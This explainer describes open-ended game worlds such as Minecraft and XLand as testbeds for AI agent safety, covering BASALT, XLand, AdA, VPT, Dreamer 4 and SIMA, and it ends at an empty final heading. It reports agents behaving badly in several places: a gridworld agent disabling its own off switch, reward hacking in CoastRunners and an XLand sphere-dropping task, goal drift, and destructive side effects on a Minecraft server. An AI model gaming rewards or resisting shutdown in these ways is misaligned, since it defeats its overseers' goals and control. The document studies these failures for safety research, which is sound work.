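# Open-ended game worlds such as Minecraft and XLand as safety testbeds for AI agents

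## What open-ended game worlds are and why they are proposed for safety testing

Open-ended game worlds are simulated worlds with no single fixed goal, in which a player or researcher can choose from a very large number of tasks. The best-known example is Minecraft, the best-selling video game of all time. Another is XLand, which DeepMind built for training AI systems and described in 2021. AI researchers have long used games to measine what their systems can do. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) traces Google DeepMind's use of games back to the company's founding in 2010. Some researchers now propose using open-ended game worlds to test whether AI agents behave safely.

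An agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes a situation and acts in it to pursue a goal. In Minecraft, that could be a program that looks at the screen, steps towards a tree, looks again, and continues until it has some wood. In *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*, Andrzejewski contrasts agents with tools such as chatbots, which give one answer and then wait for the next question. An agent repeatedly plans, acts and evaluates the result, so the person who set the task doesn't choose the steps and often can't foresee them. Andrzejewski adds that most problems with agents are discovered only after the agents are in use.

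If an agent's faults are first discovered in a real setting such as a hospital, they can do real harm, and working out what the agent did can mean reading through long, opaque logs. Studying agents in a board game avoids that harm, but a chess engine's good behavior is very weak evidence about a general agent, meaning one that can take on almost any task and choose how to do it. A chess engine has one goal, to win, and one kind of action, to move a piece. Nothing on the board belongs to anyone else, and there are no ambiguous instructions to misread.

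In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed BASALT, a contest in which teams train agents for Minecraft tasks that have no scoring formula. The famous successes in Go, Dota and StarCraft all came in games where a program could compute the score exactly. Outside games, they argued, any automatic score is at best a rough stand-in for what people want. They also noticed that in many Atari games, an agent that strays from the intended play gets stuck or dies, so agents driven only by curiosity, with no score to learn from, still tend to score well. Good play in such a game is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned anything about what its designers wanted, so they preferred a world in which people pursue many different goals.

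Safety researchers had already built small worlds for testing agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of simple environments that illustrate safety problems, such as whether operators can interrupt an agent and whether it avoids needless damage. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that two leading agents of the day did poorly. One learned to disable its own off switch, and both took irreversible actions in the environment that tests for needless damage. These environments are easy to run and interpret, but each poses only one problem and gives an agent little else to do.

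### Minecraft and XLand

A Minecraft world is made of cubic blocks, each about a metre across, of materials such as dirt, stone, wood, water and lava. Players can break most blocks and move them elsewhere. They craft materials into tools and need better tools to collect better materials, which creates long chains of dependent steps. Obtaining a diamond involves more than twenty sub-goals and often takes hours, according to *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests for Minecraft agents. In survival mode, players must also eat, and must shelter from or fight the monsters that appear in the dark. A player who dies drops everything and starts again from a bed or the original starting place. Players can also farm animals, trade with villagers and, on a shared server, meet other people with houses and plans of their own.

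The game requires none of this. It does have a conventional ending, the defeat of a monster called the Ender Dragon, and *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents has reached it. But players can continue after the credits, and many ignore the dragon and build cathedrals instead.

The most useful feature for experimenters may be the seed, a number from which the game generates each world. The same seed gives the same starting world, so researchers can start two agents in the same spot and compare them. They can also test an agent in a held-out world, one it never encountered in training, and the BASALT organisers did both.

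*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand as a set of walled 3D arenas. A program builds each arena from floors, ramps and ledges, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours across it. One to three players move around in first person, each carrying one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a rival for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place. A round lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

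The program generates the games as well as the arenas. It builds every goal from simple relations (near, on, seeing, holding, and their opposites) between players, objects and floors. A goal can offer alternatives: hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or stand near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Hide and seek takes two short goals, one player's being to see the other and the other's being to stay unseen. At each step the simulator checks the goal against the actual state of the world, *s*, and pays the player 1 or 0:

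$$r_g(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

Each φ is 1 if relation *j* of alternative *i* holds at that moment and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum over an alternative's relations is 1 only when they all hold, and the maximum over the alternatives is 1 when at least one has all its relations holding.

Stooke and colleagues count more than 10<sup>16</sup> layouts for an arena of nine tiles by nine, and more than 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games if each goal has three alternatives, each made up of three relations. These counts somewhat overstate the variety, since many of the games differ from a neighbour in only one small detail. The designers intended this so that difficulty could change gradually. Still, Stooke and colleagues were responding to a real limitation of earlier game-playing agents, which might face new maps and new opponents but usually had the same goals in training and testing.

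### How agents act, learn and get their scores

An agent's action space is the set of actions available to it at each step. In the BASALT version of Minecraft, these are key presses and mouse movements made twenty times a second, and the agent even has to drag items around the crafting menu. Other researchers give their agents much coarser actions. Andrzejewski's agent typed game commands, and a single command could turn 32,768 blocks into diamond. Although both agents act in Minecraft, one mistaken command can change far more of the world than one mistaken mouse movement.

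Reinforcement learning and imitation learning are two training methods that recur throughout the field. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) describes a task from the 2022 BASALT contest in which the agent had to make a diamond shovel. It received some reward for each new stage of crafting and 2,048 points for the shovel itself. Imitation learning trains a system to predict and reproduce what people did in recorded examples. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) provides 361 hours of recordings of people doing the BASALT tasks, with every video frame matched to the keys and mouse movements at that moment. An agent trained on the house-building recordings learns to press the keys that a human builder would probably press when faced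 with a similar view.

Some newer agents get no game-specific training. A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to make decisions, often through programs that the model writes. It needs a harness, the software that gives the model observations, tools and memory.

Evaluators need the ground truth about what an agent did, and in a game world they can read it from the world's internal state instead of relying on someone's judgement. For example, the Minecraft server logs the dragon's defeat, so nobody needs to watch the video to decide whether it happened. In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,581 Minecraft tasks in which a short function checks the state of the world and returns success or failure.

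A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues count clicks of the right mouse button as a proxy for the number of blocks a player has placed. This works tolerably for people who are trying to build something, but they warn against training an agent on such a count because agents could easily exploit it. An agent could, for example, click repeatedly without placing any blocks. Fan and colleagues used a more sophisticated proxy for goals that no short function can check. They trained a model on narrated YouTube videos of Minecraft to score how well a few frames of play match a written description, and used that score as the reward.

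### Success and safe conduct

Suppose an agent is told to gather wood, and the nearest wood is the wall of a house that another player has built. The agent takes the house apart and comes back with a full load. Judged by task success, meaning whether the agent reached its goal, this is a perfect result, and its inventory confirms it. Safe conduct, meaning whether the agent did anything unwanted on the way, has to be measured separately because the inventory doesn't show how the agent got the wood.

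The BASALT organisers measured harm separately from overall performance. One task was to build a new house in a village without harming the village, and the instructions gave examples of harm, such as damaging houses or farms, taking animals from their pens, and attacking villagers. The people who judged the videos answered one question about harm and another about which player did better overall. A safety score alone would be as misleading as a success score alone, because an agent that achieves nothing usually does no damage. Milani and colleagues suggest checking the judges' answers against an agent that presses keys at random, which should do best on harm and badly on everything else.

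An informal case resembles the wood example. In *AI trying to play Minecraft*, Micael reposted to a forum an account by an X user, repligate, who had put Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a Minecraft server. The model was very good at fetching gold and other resources. It also smashed the windows of the players' house every time it went in or out, instead of using the door, and left holes in the ground that the narrator kept falling into. The story shows how an agent can be useful and a nuisance at the same time, but it is one person's lively account and can't show how often such things happen.

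The broken windows are a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require. Three other terms cover failures in which the agent's aim itself goes astray:

- Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues cite an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled forever collecting bonus points and never finished the race.
- Goal misgeneralization is competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation although the training reward was correct. If every cave in an agent's training worlds happened to lie beside water, the agent may have learned to look for water, and in a new world it will walk efficiently to the nearest lake.
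- Goal drift is gradual departure from an assigned goal during one long run. Andrzejewski told an agent to fill an area with diamonds, and by its twenty-second action it was laying gold ore.

The distinctions matter because the problems need different remedies. A better score may fix reward hacking, but it does not help the agent at the lake, whose score was already correct.

### The proposal

Several groups have proposed studying such failures in Minecraft or a similar game. *From Diamond Mining to Open World Survival*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Minecraft an ideal domain for this because an agent there has so many ways to do something unintended. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* project built on an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft, with a particular interest in whether agents let their operators correct them or shut them down. Andrzejewski's reasons were practical: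 other people can rerun the experiment, alter the world to suit a new question, and see on screen what the agent is doing.

These proposals differ in how much is expected of a game, but they are all based on the claim that agents in open-ended game worlds are more like general agents than a chess engine is, and that what these agents do is still easy to check.

Researchers can test separately whether a game resembles real use and whether a program can check what agents do in it. To test resemblance, they can compare game agents with agents in real use on what they observe, what actions they can take, how long they work and where their goals come from, and see whether behavior in the game predicts behavior elsewhere. To test checking, they can measure how often a program that reads the game's state agrees with a careful human about both success and harm, and how many resources the checking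 takes. The proposal works only if a single world offers enough of both, since chess is easy to check but too unlike real use, and a live deployment is hard to check.

There is some tension between realism and automatic checking. According to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the BASALT organisers deliberately chose tasks that a program cannot easily recognise as done, because real tasks are often like that. This makes the tasks more realistic but removes the automatic check. XLand, by contrast, provides an exact check at every step for any goal its relations can express. Those relations are near, on, seeing and holding, and no combination of them can express "without harming the village".

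## How agents learn in XLand

Stooke and colleagues define an XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the arena at the start of play, including the players' positions and gadgets. The game gives every player a goal. The co-players are other programs, ranging from one that never moves to strong agents from earlier rounds of training.

How an agent should play depends on the world, the game and the co-players. Suppose an agent and its co-player each aim to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. In an open arena, the agent should walk to the nearer one. If the co-player grabs the purple sphere and runs off, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player uses its gadget to remove the agent on sight, the agent should stay hidden or remove the co-player first.

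The agent sees the arena as a small colour image, 96 pixels by 72, and senses whether it is holding anything. It also receives its own goal, but not those of other players. The goal is given as a table of numbers that encode relations, colours and shapes, although DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), calls it a text description. Between seven and eight times a second, the agent picks one of 2,100 combinations of moving, turning, grabbing and using its gadget.

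### How a goal becomes a reward

Take the earlier example of a goal with two alternatives, or options. Let *a* stand for "I hold the purple sphere", *b* for "I am near the yellow sphere", *c* for "I see the opponent" and *d* for "the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere". With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the goal is

$$g = (a \land b) \lor (b \land c \land d)$$

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the general reward formula becomes

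$$r = \max\{\min(a,b),\ \min(b,c,d)\}$$

Here are five moments from an imaginary round, in which "near" means within one metre, as it does in XLand:

| Moment | a | b | c | d | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The round begins, with the yellow sphere far away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent picks up the purple sphere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It carries the purple sphere up to the yellow one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
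| It drops the purple sphere as an empty-handed opponent comes into view | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere, still within a metre of the agent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent earns 2 points over these five moments. It can earn at most 900 in a full round. Training pushes the agent to maximise its expected total, with points at each step counting 1% less than points at the step before.

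The reward depends only on the current state of the world. An agent that snatched the purple sphere from its opponent earns as much as one that found it on the floor. Stooke and colleagues saw their agents develop a general habit of removing any player who was holding an object relevant to the agent's own goal, whatever that player was trying to do. Removing other players is ordinary play in a competitive game, but the score doesn't show whether an agent did it.

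### Choosing the tasks

The agent is a neural network that reinforcement learning adjusts after each batch of play. One part of the network estimates the reward the agent would collect by pursuing each option of its goal alone, and these estimates help it switch between options. In one recorded round, the agent was carrying a black pyramid toward an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view after about two and a half seconds. Its estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near the yellow sphere, rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead.

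Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training because they are either far too hard or far too easy. The system therefore tests each candidate task first. The current agent plays it ten times, and so does a player that acts at random. The task goes into training only if it meets three conditions, which Stooke and colleagues illustrate with sample thresholds:

- The agent hasn't mastered it (for example, it never scores above 450 in the ten tries).
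- The agent reliably beats the random player (for example, by at least 2 points every time).
- The random player does badly (for example, it averages less than 5 points).

As the agent improves, different tasks pass the test. In later rounds of training, the selected tasks had stronger opponents and more direct competition, though nobody had programmed the system to favour either.

The right thresholds also change during training, so the researchers used population-based training, in which several agents train side by side with different settings. Each agent had its own thresholds and its own learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments to its network. The system compared the agents every 100 million steps. When one agent was at least as good as another on every measure and clearly better overall, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one. It then made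 small random changes to some of the copy's settings to continue the search for good ones.

The researchers also restarted training several times, each time with a fresh network and the best agent of the previous generation as its teacher. For its first four billion steps, the new agent learned partly by distillation, meaning that training nudged its actions towards those the teacher would have chosen in the same situation. This applied only when the agent wasn't already earning reward, so the teacher mostly helped it start earning reward. The best agents of earlier generations also joined the pool of co-players. To check whether restarting was worthwhile, the researchers kept training the fourth generation, and the fifth still overtook it after the same amount of training.

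The researchers trained five generations of agents and rewarded the first two for alternately making their goal true and false. Under the usual reward, an agent whose goal already holds may lose points by moving anything, which discourages it from exploring. With neither this alternating reward nor task selection, an agent starting from scratch learned nothing useful. In a setup like the third generation's, removing task selection cut scores on the harder games by about 65%.

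### Why the scores are percentiles

A score of 300 could be excellent in a game where an opponent keeps undoing the agent's work, but poor in one where the agent scores 900 just by staying where it started. A plain average over such games mostly reflects the ones with generous rewards, and can hide a whole class of games in which the agent never scores.

Stooke and colleagues normalise the agent's score on each goal by dividing it by the best score that any mixture of their reference agents achieves on that goal, using the least favourable co-players in both cases. They then report percentiles of the normalised scores. If the 10th percentile is 82%, the agent reaches at least 82% of the reference score on nine games out of ten. They rank one agent above another only if it is at least as good at every percentile up to the median and better at one or more of them, so very high scores on a few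 games can't make up for failure on many. They also report participation, the share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward.

The reference agents came from earlier phases of the same project, so a score of 100% means matching those agents, not playing perfectly or at a human level. This way of scoring would suit safety testing, where the rare bad cases are usually the ones that matter, but the scores still measure reward.

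### Results

DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, on 3.4 million different tasks drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. At normal speed, that much play would take roughly 850 years.

The main test used 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, each with seven different co-players. None of these games or worlds appeared in training, even with the colours swapped. The table compares the final agent with the agent after two generations, when it had learned to explore but not yet to collect much reward.

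| Measure on held-out tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The remaining 5% of tasks were impossible for people too. Most required the agent to make an uncooperative player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

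The researchers also built 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, to see how the agent behaved. One puzzle had three cubes in an open room. The agent had to get the black and yellow cubes each near the purple one, but not near each other. It pushed all three together, looked at them, and then kept rearranging them for most of a minute until they happened to form a suitable line, at which point it stopped. The agent doesn't receive its reward as an input during play, so it has to recognise from the image that it has reached the goal. The researchers could tell from the network's internal activity, with at least 80% accuracy, whether the agent was in a rewarding state.

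In another task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a high floor that had no ramp. It threw objects about until a slab landed partly on the ledge, froze the slab in place with its gadget, and walked up it. It is unclear how much planning this involved. DeepMind says such behaviors often look accidental, although they occur consistently. The paper's hand-built tasks include a climbing task with much the same description, in which the agent never scored.

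Two of the smaller experiments bear more directly on safety. In one, the agent had to keep a sphere off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward while it fell. This fits the definition of reward hacking, though Stooke and colleagues don't call it that. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, which is closer to what the designers intended.

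The other experiment measured something like considerate behavior. The agent could use either of two equally distant spheres, and a co-player needed one of them. With more training, the agent increasingly chose the sphere the co-player didn't need, even though this didn't earn it more reward on average. This is a single artificial game, but it shows that researchers can measure conduct in XLand if they design a task that turns it into a visible choice.

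### Where the agent failed

The agent never scored in six of the 42 hand-built tasks, so the abstract's claim that it scores on every level a human could solve fits the generated tasks but not these. In two of the six, the co-player was programmed to follow the agent, and the agent only had to lead it to a certain floor. The agent can't see its co-player's goal, so it would have had to experiment with the co-player's behavior as it did with the cubes, but it didn't. It learned to lead the co-player after half an hour of extra training on the easier version.

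In the most instructive failure, the agent had to build a bridge to reach an object across a chasm, but it fell in and stayed there. Players could escape from anywhere in the training worlds, so the agent had never had a reason to avoid places where it could get trapped. A designer who wants a cautious agent has to make irreversible mistakes possible in the training worlds, or at least in the tests. A count of 3.4 million tasks doesn't show whether any of them allow such mistakes.

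### AdA and learning within a few attempts

The 2021 agents had a single attempt at each new task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) described a successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), that improves over several attempts.

DeepMind rebuilt XLand with simpler goals, each with a single relation or its opposite, and added rules that transform objects. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple pyramid when they come close together. The game can hide some or all of a rule from the agent. Some rules destroy an object the agent needs, so an agent that tries every combination may make the task impossible. Training therefore includes mistakes that the agent can't undo until the next attempt.

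Each attempt at a task, called a trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. When it ends, the world returns to its starting state, but AdA's memory carries over to the next trial. The network doesn't change during these trials. AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it can look back over about 1,800 steps, or six trials of the maximum length. During training, AdA had between one and six trials at each task. Its reward covered the whole series, so it could earn more reward by working out the rules early and using that knowledge later. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, in which slow training produces an agent that can learn quickly on its own.

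In a task called *Wrong Pair Disappears*, the player must hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. Touching one pair of objects together produces the cube, touching another pair together makes them vanish, and the player can't see either rule. In its first trials, AdA tries out pairs and sometimes makes the wrong one vanish, after which it can't produce the cube in that trial. Once it has found the right pair, it goes to those objects more and more directly, and after eight trials it does nearly as well as a version with extra training on the test tasks.

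AdA's score rose with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. A standard recurrent network failed to adapt. It lacked attention, the mechanism that lets a network look back at particular past moments. AdA also did better in all later trials when an expert controlled its body for the first one, even though its training had included no such demonstrations.

To compare AdA with people, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 players. Each practised on 23 tasks, then played 30 hand-built tasks that were new to both the players and AdA. People can't forget a task between tests, so each person played each task only once, with a set number of trials between one and eight. Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and AdA's improvement was at least as steep.

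That supports the claim that AdA adapts about as fast as people in XLand. It is weaker evidence about who plays better, because the human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. Their preparation also differed. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps in XLand, while the people had a short practice session and a lifetime of handling objects. The difference showed in a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which people could solve but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

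### What followed, and what these agents lack

Both agents are now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers have taken up the idea of generating tasks by the million. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source suite that brings XLand's variety to a simple grid world. It includes millions of ready-made tasks, and its example agents run millions of steps per second during training. By comparison, AdA took about five weeks to train on 64 of Google's specialised chips. A grid world lacks XLand's 3D view and physics, but it lets groups with far fewer resources run experiments of this kind, which is useful for safety tests that other people need to repeat.

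Neither DeepMind agent understands language. They receive their goals as codes with one exact meaning, so they can't misread an instruction, and testers can't find out how they would handle a vague one. They learn everything by trial and error in XLand, so an agent that has never encountered a chasm there has no knowledge of chasms from text.

XLand's agents do not set their own goals. In one test, Stooke and colleagues replaced the agent's goal partway through a round, which had never happened in training. The agent scored almost exactly as well on the new goal as an agent that had started the round with it. Much of this apparent obedience comes from the network's design, because the goal enters after the part that stores memories. The agent also had no commitment to its earlier goal. The test is therefore poor evidence about how an agent with longer-term aims would react to the same change,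 which is one reason to doubt that XLand's agents closely resemble general ones.

DeepMind's later game agent SIMA 2 acts in several 3D worlds and draws on Gemini, Google's large language model, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

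## How agents learn from human play: VPT and SIMA

XLand's agents learned by trial and error, which only works if an agent sometimes earns a reward by luck. With Minecraft's ordinary controls, that almost never happens. To get a log from a tree, a player has to hold down the attack button for three seconds, or 60 steps in a row. An agent that decided at each step at random whether to attack would succeed about once in 10<sup>18</sup> tries, and a log is only the first of many items it needs to make a diamond tool.

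People have posted a vast amount of video of themselves playing Minecraft. In 2022, OpenAI used such videos to train an agent called VPT (Video PreTraining). Google DeepMind's SIMA (2024) and SIMA 2 (2025) also started from recorded human play, but they play many different games and follow instructions in everyday language.

### Working out the key presses in a video

Imitation learning requires a record of what a player saw and what the player did, but online videos show only the first. So in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained one network to label the videos with key presses and another to play the game.

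The VPT researchers began by paying people to play Minecraft while software recorded the screen, keys and mouse. They trained the best version of their labelling network on 1,962 hours of these recordings. Such a network is called an inverse dynamics model because it works backwards from what happened on the screen to the action that caused it.

Labelling is easier than playing because the labelling network can see what happened next. If the crafting menu appears in the following frame, the player must have just pressed the key that opens it. An agent playing the game has to decide whether to open the menu before it appears, and the right decision depends on what the agent is trying to make. With *o* for a frame and *a* for an action, the labelling network estimates the action at moment *t* from all *T* frames of a clip:

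$$p(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_T)$$

The agent has to choose its action from the frames up to the present:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

On recordings that Baker and colleagues had kept out of training, the labelling network got 90.6% of key presses right and closely predicted mouse movements. They needed far fewer recordings than they used, because the agents that learned from the labels hardly improved when the labelling network was trained on more than 100 hours of play. They estimated that the recordings they needed would have cost about $2,000.

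Next they searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it was unsuitable because it had the player's face or a channel logo over the picture, or showed a different version of the game or a mode in which players don't have to gather their own materials. A filter trained on 8,800 hand-labelled images cut the collection to about 70,000 hours, and the labelling network then predicted the player's action in every frame.

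The agent learned from these labelled videos by imitation. Training adjusted the agent's weights, θ, to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

A moment adds about 0.1 to the sum if the agent gives the labelled action a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if the probability is only 10%. An agent with a low sum is good at predicting what the players in the videos would do next, and it plays by picking actions according to those predictions.

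After nine days of training on 720 graphics processors, the agent could play Minecraft at a basic level. In hour-long test games it chopped down trees, made planks, hunted animals, ate berries, fought zombies and took items from chests in villages. It had also learned the players' trick of climbing by jumping and quickly placing a block underfoot. But it made a crafting table, which players need for most tools, only about once every five hours, while the paid players made more than five an hour.

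Baker and colleagues also found that how well an agent predicted human actions was a poor guide to how well it played. After seven passes through the videos, the agent got steadily worse at predicting what the paid players did in their recordings, yet it played no worse. DeepMind's researchers later found much the same with SIMA. Evaluators therefore have to let an agent of this kind play, because they can't judge it from its predictions alone.

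### Adding rewards

The imitation-trained agent copied whatever the players in the videos tended to do and had no particular aim. Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. The agent earned a reward for each item on the way, from logs and planks through stone and iron tools to diamonds. Later items were worth more, and items that players need in bulk were worth less apiece.

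An agent that started this training from scratch earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that started from the imitation-trained one learned to mine iron ore and build a furnace, but never learned to smelt the ore. The best agent had an extra round of imitation before the reward training, using videos of players starting a new world. It then practised for about 1.3 million ten-minute games, more than twenty years of play.

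| Item obtained within ten minutes | VPT after imitation and rewards | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

VPT was the first agent known to make a diamond pickaxe. Earlier agents had found diamonds in about 0.1% of games, using simplified controls.

Baker and colleagues had to stop the agent from forgetting what it had learned from the videos. Players in the videos smelt iron, but an agent earns no reward from this skill until it has a furnace, ore and fuel. If it is rewarded for chopping wood early in training, it can forget how to smelt before the skill becomes useful. They therefore added a penalty that grew as the agent's choices moved away from those of the original imitation-trained agent. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games, and the agent never got beyond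 crafting tables.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, an agent that learned to collect diamonds without any human data by building its own model of how the game responds to actions. The failure to learn from scratch that Baker and colleagues reported therefore shows only that one common kind of reinforcement learning makes no progress with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls unless the agent starts with some useful habits.

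VPT is also a poor model of an assistant because it can't take instructions. It sees only the game, so changing its goal means retraining it with different rewards. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) calls the agent produced by the imitation stage generic and undirected, and notes that it sees only the last 6.4 seconds of play. However, Baker and colleagues trained one version on the videos' captions as well, and could steer it weakly with text.

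### Practising in a learned copy of Minecraft

VPT needed over a million live games to learn from rewards. That is fine in Minecraft, but a half-trained robot could hurt someone or break itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tried to avoid all live practice by training their agent, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded and released.

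Dreamer 4 first learned to predict how the screen would change in response to each action. This produced a playable imitation of Minecraft, in which a person using a mouse and keyboard completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat. The imitation keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes turn into something else.

The agent then learned to imitate the recorded players, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside the simulated game, where the network predicted both the images and the rewards. In 1,000 hour-long tests in the real game, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of the tests, or about seven. VPT's imitation-only agent also had no practice in the real game and learned from about a hundred times as much video, but it seldom got further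 than sticks.

Dreamer 4's success rate of seven in a thousand is far below what VPT achieved after live practice, but Dreamer 4 had never played the real game before the test. For safety research, the drawback is that training provides no exact record of events, because both the results of the agent's actions and its rewards are predictions.

### SIMA: taking instructions in many games

Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) announced the first version of SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent). The company had trained and tested it on nine commercial games from eight studios and four worlds built for research. The games included No Man's Sky, in which players explore planets and fly spaceships; Valheim, a survival game set in a world inspired by Norse myth; and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player controls a goat.

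SIMA receives screen images and an instruction such as "go to the spaceship", and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to a game's internal state, and the games don't pause while it chooses an action. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues chose this setup in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) because it lets one agent play any game that a person can play, with no special connection to the software.

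SIMA learned by imitating two kinds of recorded human play. In some recordings, one person watched the screen and told another what to do. In others, people played freely and afterwards wrote instructions that matched what they had done. SIMA also used two existing networks, one trained to match images with text and the other to predict video. Most of its training was on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

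An agent trained this way can often guess what to do without the instruction. A player standing in front of a tree usually chops it down, so an agent could learn to chop whenever it sees a tree and still predict most of the recordings correctly. To counter this, SIMA works out its preferences twice, with the instruction and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\pi_{\text{CFG}} = \pi(\text{image, language}) + \lambda\,\big(\pi(\text{image, language}) - \pi(\text{image},\cdot)\big)$$

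Here each π stands for the agent's scores for the possible actions, and λ sets how much to exaggerate. CFG is short for classifier-free guidance, a technique that researchers first used in image generators. Suppose there is a tree ahead and the instruction is to go to a spaceship on the left. These scores are invented, with λ set to 1:

| Action | Score without instruction | Score with instruction | Score after guidance |
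|---|---|---|---|
| Chop the tree | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Turn left | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The instruction lowers the score for chopping and raises the score for turning left, but without guidance chopping would still score higher, 1.5 to 1.4. With guidance, turning left scores clearly higher. Abi Raad and colleagues tested the technique in the research worlds, where it made SIMA noticeably better at following instructions.

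Google DeepMind also trained a version that never received any language, and describes its behavior as "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources when the task was to walk somewhere. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, this version succeeded 11% of the time and the full agent 34%. Experienced players succeeded only 60% of the time, partly because the judges failed anyone who did something irrelevant first, such as opening the spaceship's menu before recharging a mining tool.

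SIMA, which was trained on many games, did better on each one than agents trained only on that game, by 67% on average. Versions trained without one of the games did nearly as well on it overall as agents trained only on that game, though not at the same things. They were good at skills that most games share, such as walking down a hill, and weaker at those specific to the new game.

### SIMA 2: adding a language model

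The first SIMA could follow only short, direct instructions and couldn't reply. Google DeepMind announced its successor, SIMA 2, in November 2025, having trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of its Gemini language model, to play games. It chose a small model as a compromise, because a larger one would reason better but react too slowly to play in real time.

SIMA 2 sees the screen and writes text, which a program turns into key presses and mouse movements. The same text can include private reasoning and remarks to the user. In one example from *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a user tells the agent to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato". The agent writes to itself that this means the red house down the street, tells the user it is on its way, and goes there. It can also follow instructions in French or in emojis (an axe and a tree mean "chop down a tree"), and can ask the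 user to clarify an ambiguous request.

Most of SIMA 2's training data is human play, collected in much the same ways as for the first SIMA. The researchers mixed in some of Gemini's original training material so that the model wouldn't lose its language skills while learning the controls.

Recordings of people playing don't include the players' thoughts, so the team took a fairly small number of good recordings and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue to go with the actions. They call this "bridge data" because it links what the agent thinks and says to what it does. Some examples also show the agent standing still after finishing a task, since it might otherwise wander off and start something else.

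The reasoning in the bridge data makes SIMA 2 easier to follow, but it's weaker evidence of why the agent acts than it may seem. Gemini Pro wrote each explanation after seeing what the player had done, so the explanations are plausible but may differ from the player's actual reasons. The tomato example suggests that SIMA 2 uses its reasoning to decide what to do, but a safety researcher would still want to check whether changing the reasoning changes the behavior.

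The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Each task had a saved starting point in a game, an instruction and a function that tested whether the agent had succeeded. Contractors invented many of the tasks by looking around a game and suggesting things to do, and the team discarded any that people couldn't finish in time. Some tasks were questions about what was on the screen, and the agent was rewarded for answering correctly.

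### SIMA 2's results against people

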